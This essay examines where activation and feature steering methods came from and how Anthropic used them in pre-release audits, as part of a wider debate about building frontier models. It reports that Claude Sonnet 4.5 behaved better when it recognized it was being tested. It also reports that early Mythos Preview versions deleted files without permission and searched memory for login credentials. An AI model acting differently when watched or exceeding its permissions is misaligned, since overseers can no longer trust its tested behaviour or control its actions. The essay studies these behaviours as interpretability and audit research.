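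The demonstration did not show that feature steering was reliable. In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Anthropic researchers tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but scores fell sharply beyond that range.

Even within the safe range, the side effects were hard to predict. Strengthening a feature for "multiple perspectives" reduced measured age bias by 17%, while strengthening one for awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. In a small comparison, ordinary prompting was about as precise as steering. The researchers concluded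 that a developer would need careful evaluations before deploying a model steered this way.

### Steering in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a September 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, includes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The model often recognized that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not have carried over to real use. To check, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from 14 directions they associated with recognizing a test or a fictional situation.

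Ten of the directions were features from a sparse autoencoder. The other four each came from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting one prompt's final activation from the other's is very close to Activation Addition, which came from outside the labs.

The researchers tried the vectors on 100 scenarios in which the model could misbehave. Without steering, it never did, and it remarked that the situation seemed artificial more than 80% of the time. Steering reduced these remarks and raised the rate of misbehaviour to at most 8–9%, with most vectors producing between 0% and 5%. Steering with ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. Some of the newer model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended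 on recognizing tests, although Anthropic acknowledges that impaired reasoning from steering may explain part of the effect.

Anthropic also used interpretability methods in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and in April 2026 it reported more extensive experiments on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most advanced model to date. Some of these experiments used persona vectors, the method that Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi had developed as Anthropic fellows. The researchers wanted to know why the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Adding vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful", had the opposite effect.

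They also examined a case where the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" usually made the model stop and refuse, although one might have expected it to encourage the search. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model went back to ordinary methods. Outsiders could not have made these observations about Mythos Preview. They could look for the same effects in open-weight models, but a negative result would not show that the frontier model lacked them.

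Anthropic says little in these system cards about where its steering methods came from. In the Mythos Preview card, it attributes persona vectors to "our prior work" and links to the paper without mentioning that fellows led it. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, it cites researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire for a different technique, but nobody for activation steering or the prompt-pair method. Researchers often stop citing a method once it becomes standard, so the omission may just be habit. Still, someone who traced these techniques through the system cards alone would give Anthropic too much credit relative to outsiders.

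### Origin and adoption

A technique's origin doesn't determine whether a lab puts it into a product. The table lists what Anthropic has reported about using several techniques on Claude. The last row is the clearest example of a fellow's work becoming part of a product's safeguards, though it isn't about steering.

| Technique | Origin | Reported use on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from one pair of prompts | Outside the labs | Pre-release audit of Sonnet 4.5, in modified form |
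| Feature steering | Several groups, inside and outside labs | 24-hour public demonstration; pre-release audits |
| Persona vectors | Anthropic fellows and their supervisor, building on outside methods | Experiments on early versions of Mythos Preview |
| Activation capping | An Anthropic fellow, lab staff and collaborators; source of the idea unknown | None reported in Anthropic's announcement |
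| Rapid response to jailbreaks | An Anthropic fellow | Part of the deployed safeguards |

Persona vectors have therefore been used on a frontier model, but to investigate it before release rather than to steer it while customers use it. When Anthropic announced persona vectors, it reported no use on Claude. It also reported none when it announced activation capping, although it did offer a public demonstration on an open-weight model with Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' internals.

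These announcements are weak evidence about what Anthropic does in its products. The company has no obligation to explain how it runs Claude, and customers would have trouble telling a capped model from one that training had made more stable. The Mythos Preview card does show that work on internals affected the training of a commercial model, because Anthropic monitored features during training and sometimes corrected problems it found this way. This was monitoring rather than steering, and the company never used the features directly as a training signal.

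The rapid-response method blocks whole classes of jailbreaks after a developer has seen only a few examples. On a page that recruits fellows, Anthropic describes the method as a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, which it applies to models that pose a higher risk of serious misuse. This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and it shows that a fellow's work can go into a product. That makes it more plausible that steering methods could do the same.

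### The case for building

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research has to include frontier systems. That argument can extend to fellowship papers, even when the experiments used small models. On this view, commercial success with frontier models pays for the program, attracts mentors like Jack Lindsey and shows them which problems are worth studying.

The best evidence for this view comes from Templeton, Lindsey and their colleagues, who found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to dialogue and the idea of an assistant. Clamping it to minus two times its maximum made Claude describe itself as a person instead of an AI. This was an early sign of what Christina Lu, Lindsey and their colleagues reported 20 months later in the Assistant Axis paper, and it came from a model whose internals only Anthropic could access. If Lindsey drew on that result when he supervised Lu, access to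 a frontier model contributed to the Assistant Axis paper even though its steering experiments didn't use one.

There is no direct evidence that he did. The 2024 result was also public, so a university mentor could have read it and proposed the same project. But getting that result required access to the internals of a large commercial model, which Templeton and colleagues had because their employer had built one.

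The argument from revenue is weaker, because a fellowship program the size of Anthropic's doesn't require a frontier lab's income. Stipends and compute for 200 fellows, at about $120,000 each, have cost Anthropic about $24 million since early 2025, not counting staff time and overheads. Donors gave MATS nearly that much in 2025 alone.

### The case against building

Critics can accept most of this history and still conclude that nobody needed to build Claude. The fellows used published methods on models that anyone could download, and a charity or a public body could have paid them. The LessWrong analysis supports the critics, since it found few safety papers that needed a frontier model. Zach Stein-Perlman thinks the credit belongs to researchers and not their employers, and Ryan Greenblatt thinks outside research has probably achieved more. Their views also suggest that the same people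 could do much of this work elsewhere, although neither was writing about fellowships.

The supply of mentors is the main difficulty for this view. A foundation can replace a stipend within one budget cycle, but it takes years to train someone who can recognize a promising result in a model's activations. Alexander Turner's supervision of Activation Addition shows that such people existed outside the labs in 2023, but not that there were enough of them for the hundreds of fellows who came later.

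Outside steering research also depends on large AI developers, because they train the open-weight models it uses. If these developers had kept their weights private, most of this work would have been impossible or confined to much weaker models. Critics therefore can't claim that the research was independent of these developers.

But this dependence is a poor argument for a safety-focused organization to build frontier models. None of the steering papers from the fellowship programs discussed here used activations from an Anthropic model, and Meta and Alibaba would presumably have published their models even if Anthropic had never existed. A safety-focused organization that wanted to supply outside researchers with a model could train and publish a modest one, similar in size to the two in the persona vectors work.

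The system-card experiments are harder for critics to dismiss. Learning how much Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognizing tests required access to the model's internals. Critics can reply that the audit was necessary only because Anthropic had built the model. Anthropic's best answer is that other companies would have built similar models anyway and might not have examined them as closely. Anthropic expects other commercial models to be somewhat sensitive to recognizing tests too, though it didn't test other companies' models for this. If it is right, the audit is useful to more people than Anthropic's own customers.

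Outside researchers could also study a frontier model without building one if its developer let them read and change the model's activations under supervision. With that access, an independent auditor could have run the same experiments. This would considerably weaken the argument for building frontier models, but only if developers agreed to it. A safety-focused developer may be more willing than its competitors, or it may be just as protective of its models. Templeton and colleagues kept even Claude 3 Sonnet's size secret, for safety and competitive reasons.

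### Treating the work as a joint product

A third view is that outsiders and labs form one research system and neither can claim sole credit for the results. The forum post on model access comes close to this view, describing most MATS projects as developing techniques for export to the labs. Persona vectors fit that description well, because fellows and a lab supervisor extended an outside method and Anthropic then applied the result to Mythos Preview.

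Mixed origin is the most accurate of the three answers as history, but it doesn't answer the question about building. Suppose a project is worth 10 units when outsiders and a lab work together, 4 if the outsiders work alone and 3 if the lab does. Without the lab, the project loses 10 − 4 = 6, and without the outsiders it loses 10 − 3 = 7. These losses add up to 13, more than the whole project is worth, so they cannot be shares of the credit, and arguing over whether the lab deserves 40% or 60% would be pointless.

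Someone deciding whether to build frontier models can still use the 6, as long as they separate what the lab's frontier models contributed from what else the lab provided. If the same money and mentors would have produced 9 without a frontier model, the model added only 1. The model probably contributed little to the fellowship papers on steering, although the assistant feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a reason not to assume it contributed nothing. It accounted for nearly everything in the system-card audits.

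Supporters and critics can therefore agree that the work was joint and still disagree about building frontier models. They may disagree about how useful the audits are or how much Anthropic's models add to competition and risk, and knowing where a steering vector originated doesn't help settle either question.

### What hiring changes

Hiring makes it harder to separate the lab from outsiders, because the same person can be an outsider at one time and lab staff at another. Monte MacDiarmid, who co-wrote Activation Addition, was at Anthropic by May 2024 and co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* there. So did Hoagy Cunningham and Alex Tamkin, who had each been first author on an earlier paper that Templeton and colleagues credit to other groups, one on sparse autoencoders and the other on a related method. Meg Tong, a MATS alumna who had co-written Contrastive Activation Addition, also co-wrote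 the 2024 evaluation of feature steering.

More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company, so the fellowship adds to its staff as well as to the published literature. These hires strengthen the case for building frontier models if they do safety work that requires access to Claude, such as the system-card audits. They weaken it if they would otherwise have done similar work in public, or if they end up helping to make more powerful models. Anthropic says the fellows it hired joined to work on AI safety, but people change teams, and a better understanding of a model's internals can also improve a commercial product.

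Hiring also affects the supply of mentors. A researcher who leaves a university for a lab may supervise more fellows, with more money and better models, as Nanda's record at Google DeepMind suggests. But each such move leaves one fewer mentor outside the labs, which gives fellows who want expert supervision more reason to look for it at a lab. After enough of these moves, good steering research would need lab mentors, but only because the labs had hired them. Anyone who uses the current shortage of outside mentors as an argument for building frontier models should first estimate how many of the mentors now at labs would have stayed in universities and nonprofits without a lab's offer.
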